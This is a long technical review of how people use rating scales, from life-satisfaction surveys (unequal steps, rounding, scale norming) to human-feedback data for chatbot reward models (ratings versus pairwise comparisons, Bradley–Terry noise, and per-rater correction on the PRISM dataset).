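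One way around the problem is to compare medians, which keep their order under any increasing transformation. In the example, Group B's median stays higher. But a median doesn't measure how badly off the unhappiest people are, and a policymaker may care about them most. Liu and Netzer instead use response times. People tend to answer faster when they are far from a threshold, so response times give some information about where people are within a category.

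Other critics dispute the second premise, that every increasing transformation is equally good. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue that reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, which the evidence suggests people don't do. In their analysis of German survey data, reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic characteristics.

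This reply assumes that there are real amounts of happiness for the scale to distort. Bond and Lang say their argument still works if such amounts exist but are unknown. That seems hasty, because if the amounts exist, evidence about how people use the scale can rule out some transformations, even if it can't identify the right one.

### How people space the answers

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) used an online survey of 1,127 British and American adults to measure how far apart people consider the steps of a life satisfaction scale. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, respondents saw a line with a slider for each answer. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed, and respondents moved the others until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The movable sliders started in random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest equal steps.

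The researchers measured departures from equal steps by

*C* = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation).

*C* is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. For example, a five-point scale whose steps cover 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the range has a *C* of 0.18. The average was 0.174 in the researchers' preferred analysis, which covers the 883 people who passed both the attention and comprehension checks. About 36% of these people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and hardly anyone had a *C* above 0.5. Age, income and other characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in *C*.

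Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it isn't negligible. On an 11-point scale, a *C* of 0.174 means that the standard deviation of the steps is about half the average step. Sliders left in their random starting positions would have given a *C* of about 0.3. But imprecise answers raise *C*. Someone who believes the steps are equal but places the nine sliders carelessly will get a positive *C*, and because *C* can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out across people.

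Other methods gave broadly similar results. When the researchers told a random group of people to treat the scale as having equal steps and compared their answers with everyone else's, *C* was 0.119. Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, as Oswald did, gave about 0.14. The same comparison for weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

The Happier Lives Institute, a charity research organisation, ran a pilot survey of 128 people in Britain. When shown different ways of spacing the answers on a scale, 56% said they used equal steps. The institute also asked them to rate angles, circles and patterns at three equally spaced levels. Average ratings of the circles' darkness rose by 2.63 points from the lightest circle to the middle one and by 2.14 from the middle to the darkest. These two increases are close to equal, although equal steps in a physical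 quantity needn't look equal.

The institute then asked what 0, 5 and 10 would mean on scales for height and income. The average answers for height were almost evenly spaced, at 138, 169 and 197 centimetres. For income they were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half. A few very large answers inflated the top figure, but people may well space a scale differently for different quantities. The institute sees tentative evidence that the steps are roughly equal. The height results fit that conclusion much better than the income results do, and it is hard to know whether life satisfaction is more like height or income.

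The pilot's results on comparability were more troubling. When respondents were asked what a 10 for life satisfaction meant, 34% chose the most satisfied any human could be, and 42% chose the most satisfied they personally could become. Average satisfaction hardly differed between the two groups, but the sample was too small for this to be strong evidence. Some respondents may also never have thought about the question before the survey.

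### What unequal steps do to published results

To find out how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur re-estimated more than 40,000 coefficients from over 80 economics papers. For well-being, they reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 papers published between 2010 and 2025. They then looked for the smallest *C* that would overturn each result.

A simple decomposition makes this possible. Let *b*ₖ be the effect of some characteristic on the chance of answering above category *k*, and let Δₖ be the size of the step from category *k* to the next. The coefficient for that characteristic is then

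*β* = Σ Δₖ*b*ₖ.

If every *b*ₖ has the same sign, *β* has that sign too, whatever the steps are. But the ratio of two coefficients can change with the steps. Suppose that on a three-point scale, losing a job lowers the share of people answering above 1 and the share answering above 2 by 10 percentage points each, while a certain rise in income raises these shares by 2 and 6 points. With two equal steps of 1, the effects are −20 and +8, so losing the job matters 2.5 times as much as the extra income. If the lower step is 1.5 and the upper one 0.5, the effects are −20 and +6, and the ratio rises to 3.3.

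Some increasing relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60% of the well-being coefficients from the published analyses, but only about 25% were reversible with a *C* in the plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20. Of these coefficients, 81% belonged to control variables that the papers didn't print. Plausible relabellings reversed practically none of the results that the papers discussed and that were significant at the 5% level.

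Coefficients with smaller *p*-values were more likely to stay significant when the scale was relabelled. Of those with *p*-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under every increasing relabelling. Of those with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% could lose significance under a plausible relabelling.

The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. In studies that included both unemployment and household income, the effect of unemployment averaged two to five times that of a one-unit rise in log income, depending on which plausible step sizes the researchers assumed. In an example with 1.2 million Americans, equal steps implied that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing a *C* of 0.20 widened this to a range of $186,000 to $312,000. Correcting for shift and stretch also changed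 this trade-off in Benjamin and colleagues' newer data, so unequal steps and differences in shift and stretch can each distort the figures economists use to put a price on unemployment.

The problem also affects measures other than happiness. In papers from the five leading economics journals, relabelling could reverse the sign of about 41% of well-being coefficients, compared with 58% for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences.

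These tests only change the numbers attached to the answers, so they don't address Bond and Lang's point about differences within a category. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked this by asking for life satisfaction on both an 11-point scale and a continuous one, and the regression coefficients were nearly identical. This result is reassuring for 11-point scales, but much less so for the three-point question in Bond and Lang's example, where each category covers a far wider range.

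### Rounding to 0, 5 and 10

Relabelling also assumes that a higher answer always means a higher level. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, shows that this can fail because some people, especially those with less education, consider only the bottom, middle and top of a scale from 0 to 10. Barrington-Leigh calls this focal value rounding.

Suppose a man whose satisfaction is 8 rounds his answer to 10, while a woman whose satisfaction is 9 uses the full scale and answers 9. He appears more satisfied than she does, and no relabelling of the answers can put the two in the right order. Rounding can also bias an average in either direction, because people at 8 round up to 10 and people at 7 round down to 5. If most people are fairly satisfied, a group that rounds a lot may appear more satisfied than it is.

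Rounding could explain why education seems to do little for life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers account for income. In Barrington-Leigh's model, some respondents use the full scale and others round their answers. Allowing for rounding overturned the result for education and increased the estimated benefit of income.

Barrington-Leigh quotes other evidence of rounding at the top of the scale. In an earlier study by Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe, people who answered 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who answered 9. Some of them may really have been content with less, but that wouldn't explain a tendency to choose the bottom and middle answers as well.

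Kaiser and Lepinteur found little sign of this problem. When they asked people for the exact value they would have given on a continuous scale, most gave one within half a point of their original answer. But someone who had already simplified the scale could easily have given the same round number again.

### When one person's scale changes

A person's reporting function can also change over time. A woman might rate her life 8, then 4 after becoming disabled, and 7 two years later. She may have adapted, so that her life is again almost as satisfying as before. The same ratings could also mean that she has lowered her standards and now gives a 7 to a life she would once have rated 5.

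Bond and Lang looked for such a difference in standards in a British survey with a seven-point scale. Disabled people seemed to choose the top categories at a much lower level of life satisfaction than others did. If so, their ratings make them look more satisfied than they are. But the result depends on the assumption that satisfaction follows a normal or lognormal distribution in both groups. A different distribution among disabled people could produce the same answers without any difference in standards.

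People may also use a scale differently with practice. Barrington-Leigh cites research on a long-running German survey whose participants tended to move away from the ends of the scale over the years, possibly because they rounded less as they got used to the question. A participant's answer could therefore fall from 10 to 8 only because they understood the scale better.

One way to detect such changes is to ask people to rate their past again. Suppose a man rated his life a 6 ten years ago and rates it a 6 today, but now remembers his life back then as a 4. He remembers a two-point improvement that doesn't appear in his original ratings. The Happier Lives Institute cites work by Prati and Senik (2020), Kaiser (2022) and Fabian (2022) on such inconsistencies between people's current ratings, their remembered ratings and how much they think their lives have improved.

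If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the man's shifts then and now, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ his levels, the three ratings are

*R*₁ = *a*₁ + *h*₁

*R*₂ = *a*₂ + *h*₂

*M* = *a*₂ + *h*₁ + *m*,

where *M* is the remembered rating and *m* is any error in his memory. If his memory is accurate, *R*₂ − *M* gives the true improvement of 2, and *M* − *R*₁ gives a change in shift of −2. But if he has simply come to believe that his life used to be worse than it was, *m* is −2 and neither his life nor his use of the scale has changed. The ratings alone can't tell us which is right.

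Fabian calls this kind of change scale norming, and he argues in a 2022 paper that it undermines the use of life satisfaction ratings for welfare analysis. The pilot's question about what 10 means suggests how it might happen. If 10 is the most satisfied a person thinks they could become, its meaning changes whenever their prospects change. A student from a poor village who discovers how much better life could be may lower their rating from 8 to 6 without being any less satisfied.

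The same process might explain the Easterlin paradox. If people raise their standards as their country grows richer, average ratings can stay flat while satisfaction rises. Bond and Lang got a similar result by changing only the spacing of the scale, so the flat ratings fit at least three explanations: no improvement in satisfaction, unequal steps and rising standards. The institute concludes from research on how scale use varies between people and over time that the resulting biases are usually too small to change the direction of an effect. But even a small bias could matter for the Easterlin paradox, because the disputed effect is close to zero.

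### What vignettes and calibration questions can fix

Vignettes can't reveal a curved relationship between ratings and the levels being rated if everyone shares the same curve. For example, if all respondents report the square root of the level, they will all give a vignette the same rating, and the researcher will find nothing to correct. Models such as CHOPIT estimate the distances between thresholds, but they measure them in units of a random error, which they assume is normally distributed. Bond and Lang therefore object that even a perfect vignette correction would only put everyone on one of infinitely many possible common scales. Benjamin and colleagues' calibration questions have the same limit.

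Researchers can use calibration questions to learn something about curvature if they know the true distances between the things people rate, as with heights or equally spaced angles. They must then assume that people space the life satisfaction scale in the same way, but the pilot's contrast between height and income is a reason to doubt this.

Both tools are better suited to detecting changes in how a person uses a scale over time. If a survey repeats the same vignettes or pictures in every round, a person who rates them lower than before has probably become stricter. The correction assumes that the person sees the same level in them each time. This is plausible for pictures, but it can fail for vignettes when the correction matters most. Someone who has become disabled may see a description of disability quite differently, as Deaton did with joint pain after his hip replacement.

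A set of calibration questions could also expose people who round, since they would answer 0, 5 or 10 to everything. But correcting for a shift and a stretch wouldn't recover the detail lost to rounding. If a man answers 10 whenever his actual level is 8 or higher, his rating doesn't show where in that range he is.

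## Ratings and pairwise comparisons as data for reward learning

AI developers face the same problem when they train systems on human judgments. To improve a chatbot, they commonly collect people's opinions of its replies, fit a reward model that predicts those opinions, and train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. People can rate one reply at a time or make pairwise comparisons, and developers mostly use comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, attribute this partly to worries that numerical judgments are noisy, tiring to give and hard to calibrate between people.

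### Fitting a reward model

According to Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a trained language model with one that gives each reply a single number, *r*. They then train the model until these numbers fit the human judgments.

The simplest way to train on ratings is to minimise the squared differences between them and *r*. If several people rate the same reply, its best-fitting score is their average rating, so the model learns the raters' shifts and stretches along with the quality of the reply. If strict raters get most of the medical questions, the model will score medical replies too low.

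With comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model,

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

and choose the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. If people choose A half the time, the scores are equal. If they choose A 75% of the time, A's score is 1.1 higher, and at 90% it is 2.2 higher. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons reveal only differences between scores.

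The missing zero point does little harm in training, because adding the same number to the scores of all the replies to a prompt doesn't change which reply is better or by how much. But without a zero point, the scores don't show whether any of the replies is good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that someone who compares two poor results can at best call them equal. The unit of the scores matters more, because developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If all the reward differences double, they count twice as much relative to that penalty. The sizes of the differences also determine which improvements the training favours when it can't make all of them.

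### From one rater's order to a common scale

The argument for comparisons is roughly that a rater's choice of the better reply can't depend on how the rater uses numbers, so a reward model fitted to everybody's choices will put all the replies on a common scale. The premise is that people's reporting functions differ but each rises with the latent level. An increasing function preserves order, so a rater who gives A a higher number than B considers A better. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a similar widespread belief, that without assumptions about how people's scales differ, only the ranking of their scores is useful.

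We can reasonably assume that reporting functions are increasing, at least for ratings a person gives at about the same time. But over a long session, a rater may become stricter and give 70 to one reply and 65 to a slightly better one an hour later. Comparisons largely avoid this, because the rater judges both replies together.

A rater's ratings also preserve how they rank the replies if the scale is fine enough. On a five-point scale, a generous rater may give two replies a 5 even though one is clearly better. Asking the rater to compare the two would reveal the difference.

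Comparisons are free of shift and stretch because the rater gives no numbers, but raters still differ in how they compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts compared pairs of paintings labelled A and B, with ties allowed. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did in 25.7% of comparisons. The share of comparisons that A won ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across experts.

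| | Pairwise comparison | Numerical rating |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar replies is better | Kept | Lost if both get the same number |
| How much better it is | Lost, except through inconsistent choices | Kept, in the rater's own units |
| Whether either reply is good | Lost | Kept, by the rater's own standard |
| What varies between raters | Consistency, use of ties, a preference for one position | Shift, stretch, thresholds |

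Even if every comparison is unaffected by how people use rating scales, a model fitted to all of them won't necessarily recover a common scale. Comparisons show only the order of the items, so the distances between them have to come from somewhere else.

### Three raters and two replies

Suppose three people rate replies A and B from 0 to 100.

| | A | B | A minus B | A minus B if the third rater's stretch is ten times the others' |
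|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 60 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Second rater | 60 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Third rater | 20 | 90 | −70 | −7 |
| Total | 140 | 200 | −60 | 3 |

Two of the three raters prefer A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their three choices also favours A, by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But the sum of the ratings favours B by 60 points. If all three use the scale the same way, the third rater gains far more from B than the other two lose, and the majority's choice is worse overall.

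However, the third rater may spread ratings out more. If that person's stretch is ten times the others', the gap of 70 represents the same difference in quality as a gap of 7 on the other raters' scales, and the sum favours A by 3 points. The ranking changes if the third rater's stretch is more than seven times the others'.

Among the people Benjamin and colleagues studied, stretches rarely differed by more than a factor of four. A fourfold difference would still leave B ahead, by 17.5 points to 10. But annotators of chatbot replies may differ more than the people in that study.

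In both cases the comparisons give two votes for A and one for B, so they can't show whether the third rater cares more or only uses bigger numbers. Standardising each person's ratings has the same effect as counting votes. With only two replies, each person's z-scores are 1 for the preferred reply and −1 for the other, so their sum also favours A. Both methods remove the effect of the third rater using bigger numbers, if that is what caused the gap of 70, but they also remove any real difference in how much the replies matter to that person.

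### What a sum of ratings presupposes

If the same people rate both replies and each has a straight-line reporting function, the difference between the totals is

Σ*R*ᵢ_A − Σ*R*ᵢ_B = Σ*b*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ_A − *h*ᵢ_B).

The shifts *a*ᵢ cancel. If the first rater added 20 points to everything, the totals would be 160 and 220, and B would still lead by 60. Comparing totals therefore requires no correction for shifts as long as the same raters judge every option. If three people rated A and three others rated B, the shifts would not cancel. If A's raters were on average 20 points more generous than B's, they would add 60 points to A's total and erase B's lead.

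The stretches *b*ᵢ don't cancel, even when everybody rates everything. People with a large stretch have more influence on the total, just as they do on the average result of an experiment. How much harm this does depends on who they are. Dividing by the number of raters gives

average of *b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ = *b̄* · *d̄* + Cov(*b*, *d*),

where *d*ᵢ is person *i*'s true difference between A and B. If stretch is unrelated to what people prefer, the covariance is close to zero in a large group and the sum favours the right reply. In the example, the only person who prefers B also has the largest stretch. That could easily happen by chance among three raters. Among thousands it would require a systematic link, for example if people from one country both used the ends of the scale more and preferred a different style of reply.

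Summing ratings also assumes that each rater's steps are equal, as discussed in the previous section, and that it makes sense to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A majority vote doesn't need equal steps, because it uses only which reply each person prefers. But it also weighs some people's gains against others' losses, and treats them all as the same size.

### Noise as the unit of measurement

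Comparisons do contain some information about intensity, because people make mistakes. Someone who sees a large difference between two replies will rarely choose the worse one by accident, while someone who sees a small difference will do so often. To describe this, we can add a noise level *T* to the Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*h*_A − *h*_B)/*T*)).

Doubling the noise, *T*, has the same effect as halving all the differences in quality. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person who judges a pair correctly 90% of the time does so only 75% of the time when the noise doubles. Choices alone can't show whether a rater is careless or sees a smaller difference. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about a reward with several components, where multiplying all the component weights and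 the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

The standard model sets the noise to one, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows when deriving it from a more general model. A difference of 1 between two scores therefore means one unit of noise, much as CHOPIT measures health in units of people's random error. Using noise as the unit can decide which reply wins. Suppose the three raters' numbers are their true levels on a common scale, all three have the same noise, and each compares A and B many times.

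| Noise | First two raters choose A | Third rater chooses A | All choices for A | Fitted scores favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 67% | A by 0.69 |
| *T* = 2 | 92% | 0% | 62% | A by 0.47 |
| *T* = 20 | 56% | 3% | 38% | B by 0.47 |

The three people have the same opinions in every row, but the pooled model ranks A higher if they choose carefully and B higher if they choose carelessly. The ranking switches at a noise level of about 4.6 points. Careless choices give the better answer here because, with a lot of noise, the chance of choosing a reply rises almost in proportion to its advantage. With little noise, an advantage of 70 points has barely more effect than one of 5, since a person can't choose B more than 100% of the time.

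In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility this can lose. They assume that all users have the same noise level and that their utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the users' scales are already comparable. Suppose each user makes a single comparison, with noise low enough that they would choose the best possible option over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time. For any given method, there are then groups of users for whom it achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average utility. This is a worst case, and ordinary groups may lose much less, but adding more users doesn't eliminate it.

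When training can change a model freely, fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's choices amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each option by the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which the US government gives to such students. Preference learning gives these students too little weight because it counts how often people prefer a reply and mostly ignores how strongly they prefer it.

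### When some people choose more consistently

People also differ in how noisy their choices are, which can distort comparisons in much the same way as stretch distorts ratings. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. At the smallest difference between bars, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person would make the estimated gap between the same two bars six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least. Judging angles isn't the same as judging chatbots, but because the experimenters set the angles and knew the correct answers, it is clear that the participants differed in consistency rather than opinion.

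One remedy is to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) assumes that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with a certain probability and otherwise picks at random. This reduces the influence of careless raters. But the model gives each item one score for all raters, so it can't represent someone who cares more than others about the difference between two items.

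Uneven noise can produce the wrong ranking even when everyone agrees on the right one. In Xing's example, A is the best of three items and C is the worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because the flaw in C is obvious only next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but with equal numbers of each comparison, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

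Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the replies of two language models. If each of the 32 models had a single score, the log odds of model A beating model B and of model B beating model C would add up to those of model A beating model C, apart from chance. The discrepancy accounted for 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (*p* = 0.008). Single scores therefore can't fully explain the votes, but they come close. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (*p* = 0.06), and disagreement between voters could have produced the same pattern.

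In the experiment with the bars, people chose faster when the difference was larger. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained practically no information about the size of the difference, but the response time added a little. Liu and Netzer's proposal for happiness surveys relies on the same tendency. However, people also differ in how fast they work, so response times would need their own correction.

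### Asking how much better

Developers can instead ask people directly how strongly they prefer one response to another. Whitfill and Slocum compare two models on three prompts. The first model fixes a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and the second makes two small improvements in style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is much less valuable. They prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best model available. They also don't think the frequency of people's choices can show how strong a preference is, because nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they will prefer one without dangerous medical advice.

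Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers said this took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better reply. Since the question is about a difference, a labeller's shift cancels out. The stretch remains, and a rich labeller may well name larger sums than a poor one for the same improvement, so they divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. Like other forms of standardising, this can also remove real differences in how much people care. The loss matters less here than in the example with three raters, because the aim is to recover the developer's preferences, not to add up those of different people.

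A model trained on the amounts predicted other amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons, so the labellers' answers must contain a pattern that a model can learn. The result is weaker evidence that the amounts measure importance correctly, because the model was tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on.

### Recovering an order from ratings

Ratings contain more information than each person's ranking, even if we want only an order. Wang and Shah prove this for reviewers whose reporting functions can be any increasing functions. In their simplest case, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so a method based on rankings can only guess which is better.

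Choosing the paper with the higher score is not always better than guessing. Suppose two papers have true values of 0.8 and 0.3 and are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one who reports the true value and one who adds 1. The second reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, so this rule is right half the time. Wang and Shah's method picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability above one half that rises with the gap between the scores. One version uses (1 + *g*/(1 + *g*))/2, where *g* is the gap.

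| | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Chance of choosing the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer gets the better paper | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Second reviewer gets the better paper | 1.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

The average chance of a correct choice is 57%. The method works because the gap between the scores is larger when the generous reviewer has the better paper, which is when the higher score is the right choice. It beats guessing for any pair of reporting functions, but the advantage can be tiny. If the second reviewer added 100 instead of 1, the chance of a correct choice would be 50.002%.

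Wang and Shah extend the result to larger problems, where their method beats any method that uses only rankings if every true order is equally likely beforehand. They also warn that the method may not suit quick online tasks, because hurried workers' scores may not match the order in which they would rank the items. Much reward data comes from such tasks. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep ratings, but it doesn't show how to add them up, since the method recovers only an order.

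Coarse ratings can require many raters to produce an accurate ranking. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies users who approve every item above a personal threshold and reject the rest. All users agree on the true order and make no mistakes. Only a user whose threshold lies between two items rates them differently and so shows which ranks higher. Because the thresholds aren't known in advance, the number of users needed for a nearly perfect ranking of *n* items grows as *n*². With pairwise comparisons, the number of questions grows only as *n* log *n*. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 users against fewer than 700 comparisons.

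Differences in scale use are helpful in this model. If everybody had the same threshold, a million users would still only divide the items into two groups. But the model leaves out real disagreement, so we can learn little from it about people who want different things from a chatbot.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the boundary between good and bad. In its simulations, the best use of a fixed budget was to collect ratings for a rough picture of all the items, then use comparisons to sort out the best ones. But the model doesn't correct for differences in how people use the scale. It uses one boundary for all raters, so when a strict person dislikes an item, the item's score goes down.

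*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) likewise uses ratings early and comparisons later, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the rating. Goldberger and Rudi acknowledge that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. They also found that a method can easily overvalue ratings, because a rating gives some information about how good the items are on average, which makes every item's score less uncertain but doesn't help to choose between them.

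### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings is a rare case in which the same people both rated and compared the same things. The researchers selected 50 Chinese paintings in each of three categories, and five experts per category judged them on composition, colour and three other aspects. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

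The experts had seen reference paintings for each score, yet they used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Experts in different categories rated different paintings, which may explain some of the variation. But it is unlikely to explain why one expert gave mostly extreme scores and another gave few, because the researchers had chosen good, medium and poor paintings in each category.

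The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everyone produces the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Shift and stretch can't explain this difference directly, because *W* depends only on how each expert ranks the paintings, though Zhao and colleagues present it as a sign that comparisons reduce differences in scale use. Ties are a likelier cause, since fifty paintings have to share five scores, and an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s hardly distinguishes between the paintings. Each painting also appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert, so occasional mistakes had less effect on the ranking.

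Comparisons kept part of their advantage when the researchers turned the ratings into choices between the same 612 pairs. Agreement beyond chance was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. The experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them, which may have helped them agree. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about 7, so ratings from more experts might have done as well in the same total time.

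The researchers then used the comparisons to order the paintings. To place them on the scale from 1 to 5, they used as anchors a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average with these anchors and 0.282 without them. Both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the anchors are in the right place, and if the whole panel is strict, the final scores will be strict too.

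### Letting people choose their own scale

Kharyal and colleagues avoid a common scale. To train simulated robots, they have a person watch short recordings of a robot's movements and sort them into ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". An earlier method for such ratings sets numerical boundaries for the classes and pulls the predicted rewards in each class toward its midpoint. The new method takes one recording from each class, ranks these recordings by predicted reward, and penalises the reward model when its ranking differs from the person's. It uses only the order of the classes, so it doesn't need numerical boundaries or equal steps between classes.

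Eight people tried it, and each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two tasks. They chose how many classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one recording in a class. Despite these differences, robots trained with the new method learned faster and performed better on both tasks than those trained with the earlier one (*p* < 0.006). In simulations, the new method also matched or beat comparison-based methods given the same number of labels.

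These results are encouraging for ratings, but they don't test whether ratings from different people can be pooled. Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so one person's shift or stretch couldn't affect another's results. The method also doesn't determine how strongly a person prefers one class to another, since any reward function that orders the classes correctly fits the ratings equally well. To train one model on everyone's ratings, they would have to decide how the third class on one person's four-class scale compares with the third class on another's twelve-class scale.

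## Correcting for raters' scale use in reward data

To train one reward model on many people's ratings, developers need to know how one person's numbers relate to another's. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) proposes a method for this called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Like the shift-and-stretch model, it describes each rater by a straight line. But it has no calibration questions, so it compares people's ratings with a reward model's scores.

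### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj's main data come from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and rated the replies from 0 to 100. Each participant has a permanent identifier, so a researcher can collect all the ratings that one person gave. The method has four steps:

1. Train a single reward model on everybody's choices between replies. It gives reply *j* a score *r*ⱼ.
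2. For each rater *i*, fit a straight line that predicts their ratings from these scores, *R*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*r*ⱼ + error. The offset *a*ᵢ shows how high the person rates in general, and the slope *b*ᵢ shows how much their rating rises when the reward model's score rises by one.
3. Estimate how much offsets and slopes really vary between people. The fitted values vary partly because of noise, so subtract the variance that noise alone would produce. Call what remains *τ*².
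4. Pull each person's values toward the average. The shrunken value is *ω* × (own value) + (1 − *ω*) × (average value), where *ω* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *V*) and *V* is the noise variance of that person's estimate.

On PRISM, the offsets had a variance *τ*² of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. Single ratings had a noise standard deviation of 23.5. For someone with five ratings, *V* is 23.5²/5 ≈ 110, so *ω* is 115.7/(115.7 + 110) ≈ 0.51. If this person's ratings average 20 points more than the typical rater's, the method estimates that their offset is about 10 points above average. With 20 ratings, *ω* would be 0.81 and the estimate would be about 16 points.

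Raj uses the same noise level for every rater. A careful rater and a careless one therefore get the same weight if they have rated the same number of replies, even though the careful rater's ratings are more informative.

### Results on PRISM

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people by fitting the lines to four fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives more weight to large errors.

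| Prediction | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Fitting a separate line for each person and applying shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everybody. Most of the reduction came from the separate lines, and shrinkage removed a further 0.4 points. The remaining error of 23 points on a 100-point scale is large, so differences between people's lines explain only a small part of why ratings are hard to predict.

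Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the offset remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. This is expected, because Raj centres the scores within each rater, which makes the offset the person's average rating. Much of the method's success therefore comes from predicting that people who gave high ratings before will do so again. PRISM participants rated replies from their own conversations, so a high average may mean that someone is generous or that they got better replies. Within-person z-scores have the same ambiguity when people rate different things.

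That explanation is less plausible for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. Nearly everyone must have rated nearly every prompt, and the method still reduced the error by 9.66%. On this dataset, however, adjusting only the offset or only the slope made predictions worse, and they improved only when both were adjusted.

Some of the gain on PRISM came from similarities within a conversation. When Raj predicted ratings in conversations left out of the fit, the reduction fell to 5.88%. A rival method, P-GenRM, achieved 8.13% on this stricter test by grouping users into learned types, but it required more computation. Raj also checked whether six characteristics, including age, region and education, could replace the individual lines. Only gender had a clear relationship with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Benjamin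 and colleagues also found that personal characteristics explain little of how people use a scale.

### Why the order of replies stays the same

The reward model picked the reply that a person preferred in 68.34% of pairs, both before and after the correction. The correction could hardly change this figure, because a straight line with a positive slope keeps any two scores in the same order. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero.

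The correction can still change how confident the predictions are. When Raj converted the corrected scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities, the average loss on people's choices fell by 5.7%. The median pair barely changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the improvement. Raj describes them as people with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels out of the difference between two replies' scores. If the probabilities depend only on that difference, the slopes must have produced the gain.

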